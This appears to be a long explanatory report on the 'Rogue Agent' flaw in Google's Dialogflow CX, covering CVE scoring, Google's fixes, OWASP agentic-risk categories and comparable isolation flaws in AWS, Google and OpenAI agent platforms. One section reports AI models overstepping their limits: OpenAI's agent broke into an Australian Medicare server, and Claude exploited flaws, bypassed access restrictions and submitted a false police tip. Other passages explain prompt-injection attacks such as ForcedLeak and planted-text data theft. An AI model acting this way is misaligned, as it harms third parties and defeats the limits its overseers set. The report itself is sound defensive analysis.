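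Varonis reported the flaw through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, according to The Hacker News and Google's statement to Axios. Such programmes, also called bug bounties, pay outside researchers who report flaws. Cote and Tulasiram (2024), in *Introducing Google Cloud's new Vulnerability Reward Program*, announced a separate programme for Google's cloud products, with a top award of $101,010. They said researchers would deal directly with Google Cloud's security engineers, and asked researchers to describe an attacker's starting position, what the attack requires and what the attacker could gain.

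Neither company has said whether Google paid Varonis for the report, or how much.

### What did the two fixes change?

Google has not said how it repaired the flaw. Varonis writes that Google has repaired all the affected components and patched the "vulnerabilities", in the plural. This suggests that the repairs also covered the route around the service perimeter and the exposed Google credential, but Varonis does not say which weakness Google fixed in April and which in June.

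So customers can't tell how dangerous the two months between the fixes were. If the April update stopped Code Blocks from altering Google's component, attackers could no longer take over other agents, and the June update may have fixed only lesser weaknesses. If the April update fixed one of the lesser weaknesses instead, takeovers may have remained possible until June.

It is also unclear whether Google gave each agent its own runtime or kept the shared one and protected the component inside it. If the agents still share a runtime, their safety depends more on Google having found every way to interfere with it.

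### How CVEs and severity scores work

A CVE gives customers, researchers and security tools a shared way to identify a flaw, even if its finder has given it a more memorable name.

More than 400 organisations can assign CVE identifiers, according to Kovacs in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Google has been one of them since 2011 and had issued over 8,000 CVEs when Cyber Security News published *Google To Issue CVEs For Critical Google Cloud Vulnerabilities*. So Google normally decides whether a flaw in its own cloud gets a CVE.

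A CVE record often includes a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. The person scoring the flaw answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can use it over a network, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs first, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Other questions cover how badly the attack could affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data in the vulnerable system, and whether it could harm other systems.

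The answer to the last question can raise a score from high to critical, as two of the Dialogflow CX flaws show. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the answers for CVE-2025-12952, which scored 8.7 (high), and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) lists them for the flaw in its title, which scored 9.4 (critical). The answers are the same except that the scorer of CVE-2026-4764 expected serious harm to other systems, while the scorer of CVE-2025-12952 expected none.

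The flaw's severity is also medium, high or critical depending on the version of the CVSS scale. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) gives it 6.5 under version 2 and 8.8 under version 3.

Varonis calls Rogue Agent "critical" but gives no score, and neither does any other public source. Axios and The Hacker News also call it "critical", but they were reporting Varonis's findings and do not say they rated the flaw themselves. If Google had scored Rogue Agent as it scored the other two, the result would probably have been high or critical, depending on whether the scorer treated the other agents as separate systems or as part of the same one.

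### Three Dialogflow CX flaws with CVEs

The table compares Rogue Agent with the three flaws that received CVEs. All four are now repaired, and customers did not have to install anything.

| Flaw | Access an attacker needed | Possible effect | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12952 (webhooks) | Permission to edit webhooks | Wider powers, from one agent to the project | February 2025 | 8.7, high |
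| CVE-2025-13427 (Messenger) | None | Conversations with restricted agents | Versions after 20 August 2025 | 6.9, medium |
| CVE-2026-4764 (playbook import) | A login with specific roles | Possible takeover of a whole project | 15 March 2026 | 9.4, critical |
| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit one agent's playbooks | Control of other agents that used Code Blocks | April to June 2026 | None published |

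The webhook flaw is the closest to Rogue Agent in kind, because both let a developer exceed the limited rights an administrator had granted over one agent. According to *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the webhook flaw let an attacker manage resources in services associated with the project without authorisation, which could have led to unexpected costs. NVD had not made its own assessment of the flaw, so the 8.7 score is Google's own rating of a flaw in its product.

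Unlike the other flaws, the Messenger flaw did not require an attacker to log in. Messenger is a chat window that a company can add to its website. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-13427* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a way for outsiders to talk to agents meant only for approved users. Outsiders could have obtained information from these agents and triggered the agents' tasks. The Messenger flaw was the easiest of the four to reach, but it has the lowest of the three scores, presumably because an attacker could do less with it.

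The playbook import flaw had the most serious potential effect. NVD's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* says an attacker might have been able to take over a Google Cloud project. A project can hold databases and other services as well as chatbots, so a takeover would go well beyond what Varonis reported. The record does not name the required roles, so it is hard for customers to work out who could have used the flaw.

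This flaw is separate from Rogue Agent. Lutra Security credits the finding to a different researcher, Sreeram KL, and the flaw was in the import feature, not in the runtime for Code Blocks. Google also finished repairing it before releasing its first update for Rogue Agent. The two are easy to confuse because both involved playbooks and let someone with limited access gain more, and Google repaired both in the first half of 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) also dates the record of this flaw to 11 June, the month in which Google finished repairing Rogue Agent.

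### Why does Rogue Agent have no CVE?

Google Cloud's stated policy appears to favour assigning a CVE. In November 2024, the company announced that it would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its products even when customers had nothing to install. Kovacs reported that these records would carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that customers did not need to act, and that Google would publish an advisory for each on its security bulletins page. Microsoft had adopted a similar policy in June 2024, and Amazon Web Services was also issuing CVEs for its cloud products.

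The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that Rogue Agent had no CVE. As of 6 September, Google Cloud's release notes for Dialogflow had no entry on Rogue Agent. Their newest entry, from 7 May, concerns the playbook import flaw. Rogue Agent is also missing from Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* web page, which covers the period of both repairs, and from its *Security Bulletins* feed, which continues to 28 October.

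The missing bulletin is less informative than the missing CVE, because Google also published no bulletin in that period for the playbook import flaw, which was critical and had a CVE. Google used the release notes for that flaw instead.

Google may have judged that Rogue Agent was not critical, since an attacker already needed a login and could not get beyond one customer's project. This would fit the wording of the policy but not Google's handling of the other flaws. Google gave CVEs to both the webhook flaw, which was rated high, and the Messenger flaw, which was rated medium.

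Google also assigned a CVE to a similar flaw in Application Integration, a service that connects business software. According to Google's bulletin, a logged-in user with standard permissions could run code on "the shared production servers". Google repaired the flaw on 28 June 2026 and published the bulletin three months later. It rated the flaw critical and told customers that they did not need to do anything. Google did not say in the bulletin whether different customers shared those servers. If they did, the flaw was more dangerous than Rogue Agent, which stayed within one project.

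Google is not entirely consistent about assigning CVEs, though. In July 2026 it published a bulletin without a CVE for a medium-severity flaw in Developer Connect, a service that links Google Cloud to outside code repositories. In September it did the same for a critical flaw in a product for managing groups of servers. So the missing CVE doesn't prove that Google considered Rogue Agent unimportant.

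The CVE could also be late. GCVE shows that Google reserved the number for the webhook flaw on 10 November 2025, about nine months after the repair, and published the record a month later. Google's September 2026 bulletins include a flaw that the company repaired in December 2025. If Google followed the webhook flaw's schedule, it would publish a record for Rogue Agent around April 2027.

### "No action" and an audit

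Google told Axios that customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis writes that it and Google both recommend auditing playbook updates. Varonis is the only source for Google's recommendation.

The two statements are compatible if they are about different things. Customers do not need to do anything to close the flaw, because Google has closed it. They may still want to know whether someone used it earlier, which cannot be learned from the repair.

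Google has given both kinds of advice in a single notice before. A June 2026 bulletin from the company described a flaw in Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps, that had let users download other customers' source code. Google wrote that customers did not need to do anything to fix the flaw, but that those who had stored sensitive information, such as access keys, might choose to replace the keys as a precaution.

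The published statement on Rogue Agent does not advise any customers to check their records. An administrator who read only that statement could reasonably have taken no further action, and any evidence in the logs could then have expired within weeks. A clearer statement would have said that the repair required no action but that some customers should check their records.

eWeek suggests that companies with sensitive chatbots may want to look for unauthorised changes made before the June repair, which seems sensible. A company that never used Code Blocks can skip this audit. It is most worthwhile for a company that had several agents with Code Blocks in one project, let different people edit them, and kept logs from before June 2026.

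A company that finds an unexplained update will need Google's help to learn what happened inside the runtime.

### Is a CVE useful when there is nothing to install?

Security teams mainly use CVEs to decide what to fix and in what order. Kovacs counted more than 240,000 CVE identifiers as of October 2024, and a busy team has little reason to want another for a problem the provider has already fixed.

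Automated tools can make this worse by continuing to calculate a risk that customers no longer face. On 22 October 2026, GCVE listed an estimate from the EPSS scoring system that attackers had a 0.37% chance of using the webhook flaw in the next 30 days. That number is low, but Google had repaired the flaw 20 months earlier. The tag for hosted services should help, because a team can use it to filter these records out of its repair list.

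One reason to issue a CVE is that a record giving the dates of a flaw can prompt customers to check their logs before the logs expire. Other organisations can also add information to the record. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a brief assessment of the webhook flaw on the day the CVE appeared, recording no known exploitation but a "total" technical impact.

CVEs also help customers judge how well a provider protects them. In *ImageRunner* (2025), BeyondMachines says customers can't do much about another Google Cloud flaw, which was reported without a CVE, but should keep track of it to evaluate the company. Someone who searched the CVE records for Dialogflow CX would find the three flaws in the table but not Rogue Agent. However, counting CVEs can be unfair to providers that report their mistakes openly, since those that don't will appear to have fewer.

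Google has made a similar argument for openness. When it announced its policy, Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's head of information security, said that transparency helps defenders "learn from and mitigate whole classes of vulnerability", according to Cyber Security News. That applies to Rogue Agent because other companies also run customers' code inside AI products and could make the same mistake.

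On balance, Google should have issued a CVE. Doing so would have taken little effort, and with the tag it would have wasted little of anyone's time. But an identifier alone would not have been enough. The three existing records are only a few sentences long, and customers can learn far more from Varonis's report than from any of them. The most useful record would state when the flaw was open, which permission an attacker needed, what each repair changed and which logs to check. Varonis has published part of this, but a security team that relies on CVE alerts may never have seen it.

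## Is this the same as an AI that disobeys or is tricked?

No, in Rogue Agent a person changes the software around the model, and the model does nothing wrong. But the press also uses "rogue" for models that misbehave without an intruder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), for example, describes "a rogue OpenAI model" that got past safeguards on a government website. An outsider can also make a chatbot do harm by tricking its model with planted text, which is called prompt injection.

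These failures can look alike from the outside, but they have different causes and need different defences.

| | A person alters the software | A person deceives the model | The model acts without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rogue Agent | ForcedLeak and SearchLeak | OpenAI's agent on a Medicare website |
| Who forms the harmful aim? | The intruder | The attacker | Often nobody: the model chooses a forbidden way to do an ordinary task |
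| What does someone alter? | The code that runs the chatbot | The text that the model reads | Nothing |
| Main defence | Isolation and tighter permissions | Making the model harder to fool and limiting what it can reach | Training the model to respect limits, and blocking actions that break them |

### When someone deceives the model

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Someone who can add text to the model's input may therefore be able to give it instructions.

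The security firm Noma Security found ForcedLeak, which affected Salesforce, a maker of software that companies use to manage customer records. According to The Hacker News, the attack hid instructions in a web form to extract those records.

Varonis had earlier discovered SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could let an attacker steal data after one click by the victim. The Hacker News counts SearchLeak among the flaws that work by tricking the model.

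Prompt injection can be open to far more people than Rogue Agent was, since a stranger may be able to fill in a company's web form. But an attacker who relies on planted text needs the model to follow it, which it may not do, while an intruder who controls the software doesn't depend on that.

Some attacks combine the two. The Hacker News mentions that Microsoft's researchers used prompt injection to run code in Semantic Kernel, a framework for building AI agents. A company facing that kind of attack needs a model that is hard to fool and software that limits the damage when someone fools the model.

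### When the model acts without authorisation

Two AI companies reported cases in autumn 2026 in which a model did something on a real website that nobody had authorised.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

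Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the form's name and contact fields empty. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the tip was false and did not reach detectives because a filter treated it as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

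Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also stopped giving models live web access during internal evaluations.

In the OpenAI case, the company was using an agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

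OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

The direct harm was small. The website was separate from the systems that hold patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed those records. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), the non-public data was not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published it. But the website was offline by 24 September, and the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation.

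OpenAI was also slow to disclose the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see it until the next day. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

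The model in this case had a harmless task and chose an unauthorised way to complete it, so it would be misleading to say that it wanted to attack the Australian government. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly concludes that the models in earlier incidents at both companies seemed focused on their assigned tests rather than on goals of their own. In one incident, an Anthropic model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of the test, the same model stopped when it noticed that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise.

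That last detail suggests why training can help. A model that notices it has gone beyond its task can stop, and developers can try to train models to do this more reliably. They can also use controls outside the model to block its actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for attempts to escape a test environment. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

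Ordinary security matters too. If Services Australia had fixed the weakness in its server, neither a model nor a human could have used it to get in.

### Why training the model would not have stopped Rogue Agent

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a phishing message. This training changes which replies the model is likely to generate, but it doesn't affect replies that the model didn't generate.

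In Rogue Agent, the intruder could write the false login request in advance and have the software send it, so the model had no harmful request to refuse. Varonis notes that the message would still look as if the model had generated it.

The altered software could also copy conversations without prompting the model to reveal anything, so even a model that never disclosed private information could not have prevented the theft.

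At best, the model might have noticed that a user had typed a password into the chat and warned them not to share it. But the intruder would already have had the password and could have replaced the warning with another message.

A company using the safest model on the market could therefore have been just as exposed. An automatic filter on the model's output would have missed the forced reply, but one that checked every message just before it reached the user might have caught it.

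The intruder would not have had to defeat the model's guardrails, because the forced reply never passed through the model. Varonis blurs this point when it introduces Rogue Agent as the latest in a series of AI threats that includes SearchLeak and writes, correctly in a sense, that attackers can "work around AI guardrails".

Google fixed Rogue Agent in June 2026 by repairing the runtime. This did not make any model better at recognising planted instructions, so customers' chatbots may still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

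### What a harmful message can tell an investigator

Suppose a customer sends the insurer a screenshot in which the claims bot asks for a password. The insurer can't tell from the screenshot whether the model wrote the request, because a forced reply would look the same.

If the insurer has a record of what the model produced at that moment, it can compare this with the message the customer received. If they match, the model probably wrote the request, and the next step is to read everything the model had been given. An outsider may have planted text there, or the insurer's own instructions may have been badly worded. If neither explains the request, the model may have behaved badly.

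If the two don't match, the message came from the software, but not necessarily because of an attack. Developers also send fixed replies, like Google's "Good morning" greeting, so the insurer would have to find out whether one of its developers wrote the message.

This comparison works only if a company has the records and an intruder could not have changed them. Many companies may not keep them, and Google's logs could not have replaced them because they did not record the altered software.

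The chatbot could not be relied on to explain a forced message. If the message appeared in the conversation history, the model might treat it as its own and invent a reason for it.

AI companies can more easily investigate a model that has acted without authorisation, because the model's record shows what it did. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. A similar review of the models behind hijacked Dialogflow agents might have found nothing wrong, even if the agents were asking users for their passwords.

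A wrong diagnosis could leave the problem unfixed. If the insurer blamed the model, it might spend a week rewriting the claims bot's instructions while the intruder kept reading conversations. If it blamed an intruder when the cause was planted text, it might reset every developer's password and leave the text in place.

### What OWASP means by "Rogue Agents"

OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The tenth category is called "Rogue Agents", so Varonis's discovery might seem to belong there.

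The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), describe the category in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is Replit's AI coding agent, which deleted a customer's live database. OpenAI's agent on the Medicare website matches the part about self-directed action. Rogue Agent fits the description poorly because the intruder, not the agent, directs the action and does the concealing.

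Some companies' summaries of the list describe the category more broadly. Snyk's *Rogue agents* includes "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. A claims bot that collects passwords for an intruder would fit both descriptions.

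By contrast, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says that an outside attack can start the problem, but that the category covers how the agent behaves afterwards, not the intrusion. Varonis mainly found a way to intrude, which suggests that the flaw doesn't fit the category well.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". In Dialogflow CX, an agent is the whole chatbot, including its code, and an intruder could make the chatbot depart from its purpose. But OWASP's list is mostly about what Sotiropoulos and colleagues call "autonomous, goal-driven agents", and hijacking a chatbot does not give its model a new goal.

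Other categories fit better, though none fits exactly.

Unexpected Code Execution is the closest match to the cause, since Rogue Agent involved code that ran with more power than it should have had. However, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says crafted prompts or poisoned inputs trigger this failure, and Auth0 describes an agent that generates the dangerous command itself. In Rogue Agent, a person wrote the code and put it in a field that Google provided for code.

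The category Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers poisoned runtime components, which sounds like the component that Varonis altered in Dialogflow. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues tie the category to systems that connect agents to outside tools and to one another, whereas the altered component was Google's own.

Identity and Privilege Abuse fits both an editor's ability to exceed the limits an administrator had set and the exposed Google credential. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe agents that use leaked credentials to go beyond their intended scope, and the main Rogue Agent attack did not need a leaked credential.

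Human-Agent Trust Exploitation best describes the danger to users. TechRepublic defines it as manipulating people or extracting sensitive data by exploiting their excessive trust in agents, and the false login request would have done that. But this category does little to explain how the intruder got control of the chatbot.

Rogue Agent could affect many agents at once because they all depended on the same altered component. The flaw is most easily mistaken for Cascading Failures, which Auth0 defines as a single fault that spreads and grows across a network of agents. It doesn't fit that definition because the agents did not pass the fault to one another.

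A security team could reasonably file Rogue Agent under Unexpected Code Execution for its cause and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation for its effect. The team would still need to add that the underlying problem was weak isolation, which appears in none of these headings and which researchers have also found on other AI platforms. ForcedLeak and SearchLeak are easier to classify. They belong under Agent Goal Hijack, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data.

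### Is one broad label useful?

One could reasonably call all of these failures "rogue agents", because a broad label lets people report a problem before they diagnose it. A customer who gives a chatbot their password loses the same thing whether an attacker hijacked the chatbot or tricked its model. The customer can't see the cause, and the company has to warn them in either case. The company may not know the cause at first either, and it should take the chatbot offline before it finds out.

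The argument is weaker for models that act without authorisation, because the harm often falls on someone other than the user. The Medicare breach affected an Australian agency that had never chosen to use OpenAI's agent. Philadelphia's police were not using Claude when they received the false tip.

The main argument against the broad label is that it hides what needs fixing. Google had to repair a runtime, which only Google could do. A company facing prompt injection has to reconsider what its model reads and can access. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to work on its model's behaviour and the limits of its test environment, while Services Australia had to secure a server. Someone who hears only that an agent "went rogue" can't tell which fix is needed or who should make it.

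The label also distorts the evidence about AI models. A researcher who counted Rogue Agent as a model disobeying would overstate how often models disobey. If a company dismissed the Medicare breach as another software flaw, it would miss that a model had found and used the flaw without anyone asking it to.

The broad label is therefore useful for first reporting a problem but not for explaining it. "Hijacked chatbot" would have been a clearer name for Varonis's discovery than "rogue agent", because "hijacked" means that somebody else was in control.

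## Have similar flaws been found in other AI agent platforms?

Yes, since 2024 security firms have found permission or isolation flaws in AI platforms from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and others. The case closest to Rogue Agent involved Amazon's AgentCore, where someone who controlled one agent could read what other agents in the same account had stored about their conversations. The published cases do not show how common such flaws are.

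### The published cases

The problem is older than Code Blocks. In 2024, the cloud security firm Wiz found ways to get past the isolation between customers on Hugging Face, where developers share and run AI models, and on SAP AI Core, which businesses use to train and run them. Both services ran code that customers supplied, and both companies fixed the problems.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face. Davison (2026), in *What the OpenAI security incident teaches us about workload identity*, reports an outside expert's view that the incident shows how an autonomous system can pursue a goal across technical boundaries. By that description, it seems more similar to the Medicare breach than to Wiz's findings.

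More recent findings concern agents specifically. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes another flaw in Dialogflow CX. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents that developers build themselves. Unit 42 also studied AgentCore, a similar service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). BeyondTrust (2026) tested the part of AgentCore that runs code for agents.

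In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts, and Noma Security described a pattern it calls Workflow Identity Hijacking.

| Case | Finder and publication date | Access an attacker needed | Boundary that failed | What was exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX tools | Tenable, October 2025 | Permission to edit an agent's tools | Limits on which other programs an editor could run | Programs on two Google Cloud services | Google fixed it and paid a bounty |
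| Vertex AI Agent Engine | Unit 42, 2026 | Control of one agent | Limits on an agent's default account | All the files in the project's Cloud Storage, and some of Google's restricted software | Google revised its documentation and advised customers to use their own accounts |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | BeyondTrust, March 2026 | A way to run code in the sandbox | The barrier between the sandbox and the internet | Data that the sandbox could read | AWS declined to fix it, then did so after publication |
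| AgentCore starter toolkit | Unit 42, April 2026 | Control of one agent | Permissions separating the agents in an account | Other agents' memories and software | AWS added a warning to its documentation |
| Rogue Agent | Varonis, July 2026 | Permission to edit one agent's playbooks | Isolation between the agents in a project | Other agents' conversations and replies | Google repaired it in two stages |
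| ChatGPT containers | Check Point Research, September 2026 | An account, and a way to get planted text into the victim's chat | Isolation between accounts | The victim's chat and connected apps, such as Gmail | OpenAI shut down the shared service |
| Workflow Identity Hijacking | Noma, September 2026 | The ability to send an email or fill in a form | Checks on who was making a request | Whatever the workflow could read | None, because Noma described a general pattern |

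No published account of these cases reports a real attack. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because most of the accounts do not state whether the vendor looked for one.

The main causes of these cases are shared runtimes, default accounts with too much access, and editing rights that let people run code. Some cases have more than one cause. Rogue Agent, for example, combined a shared runtime with such an editing right.

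### Shared runtimes

The ChatGPT case is the most similar to Rogue Agent in this respect. ChatGPT runs code for users in containers, and OpenAI prevents different accounts' containers from communicating directly. But all the containers could reach one internal service, which they used to install software. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could leave data there for any other to read.

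In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. It did this during a single ordinary reply, so the victim would have noticed nothing.

The ChatGPT flaw crossed a more important boundary than Rogue Agent did. Rogue Agent exposed a company's agents to people who could already edit one of them, while the ChatGPT flaw could expose one customer's data to a stranger. The ChatGPT flaw also shows that separate containers are not always enough, because programs in different containers may still be able to communicate through a shared service.

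The ChatGPT flaw gave the attacker less control than Rogue Agent did. The shared service could only carry data, so the attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to read planted text and follow it. An intruder using Rogue Agent controlled the software directly. The ChatGPT attack therefore required both an isolation failure and prompt injection, and preventing either would have stopped it.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had shut down the service involved. This closed the channel, but Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have the same design weakness.

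### Sandboxes that could reach the internet

Two cases resemble the weakness that let Code Blocks send data out past a service perimeter.

AWS had advertised AgentCore's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that may be unsafe. BeyondTrust found that code in AgentCore's sandbox could still exchange data with an outside server and receive commands from it.

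An attacker first had to get code into the sandbox. BeyondTrust argues that this may be fairly easy, because an outsider could trick an agent into writing harmful code or tamper with one of the more than 270 software packages in the sandbox. The attacker could then send out only what the sandbox had permission to read, which might be nothing important or might include a company's customer files.

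BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS released a fix two months later. AWS soon withdrew the fix because of unspecified "other factors", and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. It scored the flaw 7.5 (high) and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

At that point AWS said the service was operating as expected, because the sandbox needed the open connection to reach Amazon's storage service. But on 15 April 2026, 30 days after BeyondTrust published its findings, AWS closed the route. The public report probably contributed to this decision. AWS's reversal suggests that a vendor may call a behaviour intended partly because it is hard to change.

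ChatGPT had a similar problem. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way for messages and uploaded files to leave the environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to VPNCentral's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration*, OpenAI stated on its help pages that this environment could not make direct outbound requests. VPNCentral adds that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026 and that Check Point saw no indication of real attacks.

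Google, AWS and OpenAI all told customers in their documentation that code in a particular environment could not contact the outside world directly, but researchers found a way around the restriction in all three products. This is the most consistent pattern in the collection.

These two cases do not closely match the main Rogue Agent attack, though, because a route to the internet alone does not give one agent control of another. BeyondTrust praises AWS for running the interpreter in lightweight virtual machines and says some other companies that host agents isolate them less effectively. The agents in a Dialogflow project lacked such strong isolation from each other.

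### Default accounts with too much access

An agent needs an account of its own to open files or use other cloud services. If the developer does not choose one, the platform may supply a default. A default with many permissions lets the agent work immediately, but anyone who takes over the agent gains those permissions too.

Unit 42 deployed a test agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine and found that its default account could read everything in the customer's Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. If the insurer had built its opening-hours bot there and kept photographs of its customers' accidents in the same project, someone who took over the bot could have downloaded the photographs, even though the bot didn't need them to answer questions about opening hours.

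The account also gave the researchers access to restricted Google software, including packages that help run Agent Engine, though they could not open every restricted location they found. The default settings included a broad authorisation for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the further permissions needed to use it.

When Unit 42 asked whether an attacker could have altered the software that other customers used, Google replied that its controls prevented this. In Rogue Agent, by contrast, an intruder could change a Google component as well as read it. With read access alone, an intruder might have learned how the Dialogflow runtime worked, but could not have used the runtime to send messages as another agent.

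AWS offers a starter toolkit for AgentCore that sets up an agent and automatically creates a role for it. Unit 42 found that this role gave access to every AgentCore agent in the customer's AWS account. An attacker who controlled one agent could read or alter the others' memories, download their software and run them. Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode".

An AgentCore memory can store both recent and older conversations, so the exposure could be wider than in Rogue Agent, where the published evidence covers only conversations in progress.

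Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025 and, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, published it on 8 April 2026. AWS added a warning that the default roles were for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". In late June, Torkura (2026) wrote in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that the toolkit still came with an overly permissive role.

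AWS has a reasonable defence, since a broad role helps developers try out the product, and customers can see the permissions and replace them with narrower ones. In its published guidance on agент identities, AWS puts companies that reuse some roles across agents at the lowest maturity level. At the next level, each agent has a dedicated role.

But a dedicated role isn't enough if, as in this toolkit, it gives an agent access to all the other agents. People who use a starter toolkit are less likely than experts to rewrite the permissions it creates, and a test project can easily become a working product without anyone reviewing its settings. A narrower default would protect everyone who used the toolkit, not just the careful developers the warning may protect.

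Noma's pattern also depends on an account with broad access. Suppose the insurer connects an AI assistant to a public mailbox and lets it look up answers in the finance department's files. A stranger emails to ask how much the company paid in claims last month, and the assistant finds the figure and replies. The stranger didn't have to hack anything or trick the model, because the insurer built the assistant to use its own access to answer anyone who writes in.

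In *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026), a security executive compares this kind of flaw to the "confused deputy" problem, which researchers identified in 1988. In that problem, a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Like Rogue Agent, Noma's pattern gets around defences that look only for a manipulated model, but the two otherwise have little in common. A stranger can use Noma's pattern without a login, and each company has to fix the system it built. Alger's article doesn't name any affected platform, so the pattern is weaker evidence about vendors than the other cases in the table.

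The same executive says most large companies already have this failure in their working systems. The article gives no figures to support this, and the executive works for BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling access.

ServiceNow, a business software company, had a different kind of identity failure in its AI platform. According to Silverfort's *Agent hijacking & lateral movement*, attackers could impersonate users because of a fixed credential and weak identity checks. The main problem was how the platform verified users, rather than how much access an agent's account had. Researchers disclosed the flaw in December 2025, and it received a CVE. Silverfort says ServiceNow fixed it quickly.

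### Editing rights that let people run code

Tenable found that someone who could edit a Dialogflow agent's tools could also use the permissions of a Google-managed account. This let them start programs on Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, Google services for running code, without having permission themselves to use either.

Suppose the insurer had a program on Cloud Run that sent payments for approved claims. An administrator might have let a contractor change how the opening-hours bot looked up branch addresses, but not use the payment program. The flaw could have let the contractor start that program anyway. The damage would have depended on what other checks the program made.

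This flaw is like Rogue Agent in that permission to edit part of a chatbot gave its holder much greater power. It is also like the webhook flaw that Google fixed in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) indicates that the webhook flaw involved the same Google-managed account. Tenable reported its finding only four months after that fix, so Google seems to have closed one route to the account but left another open.

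Tenable called the flaw "critical" in the text of its advisory but labeled the risk "Low", without explaining the difference. Google rated the flaw S1, normally the second most serious level on its internal scale. Tenable may have lowered its label in September, when Google commented on the flaw's impact after doing its own tests, or the label may be a mistake.

Google fixed the flaw on 11 October 2025, 123 days after Tenable reported it, and Tenable published its advisory 12 days later. AWS took 226 days to permanently close the route out of its sandbox. The seven months Google took to fix Rogue Agent therefore look slow but not exceptional. AWS's withdrawn fix also shows that a quick repair to a runtime can fail, although Google has not said whether this happened with Dialogflow.

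AgentCore had a similar problem with permission to use a tool. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that anyone who could run a customer's custom code interpreter could in effect use all the permissions the customer had given it. An administrator who meant only to let a colleague run calculations might also have let them open every file the interpreter could read. That report concentrated on interpreters with internet access, and Sonrai's *Sandboxed to Compromised* extended the research to sandboxed ones.

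Neither case required agents to share a runtime, so running Dialogflow agents in separate runtimes would not have removed the flaw that Tenable found.

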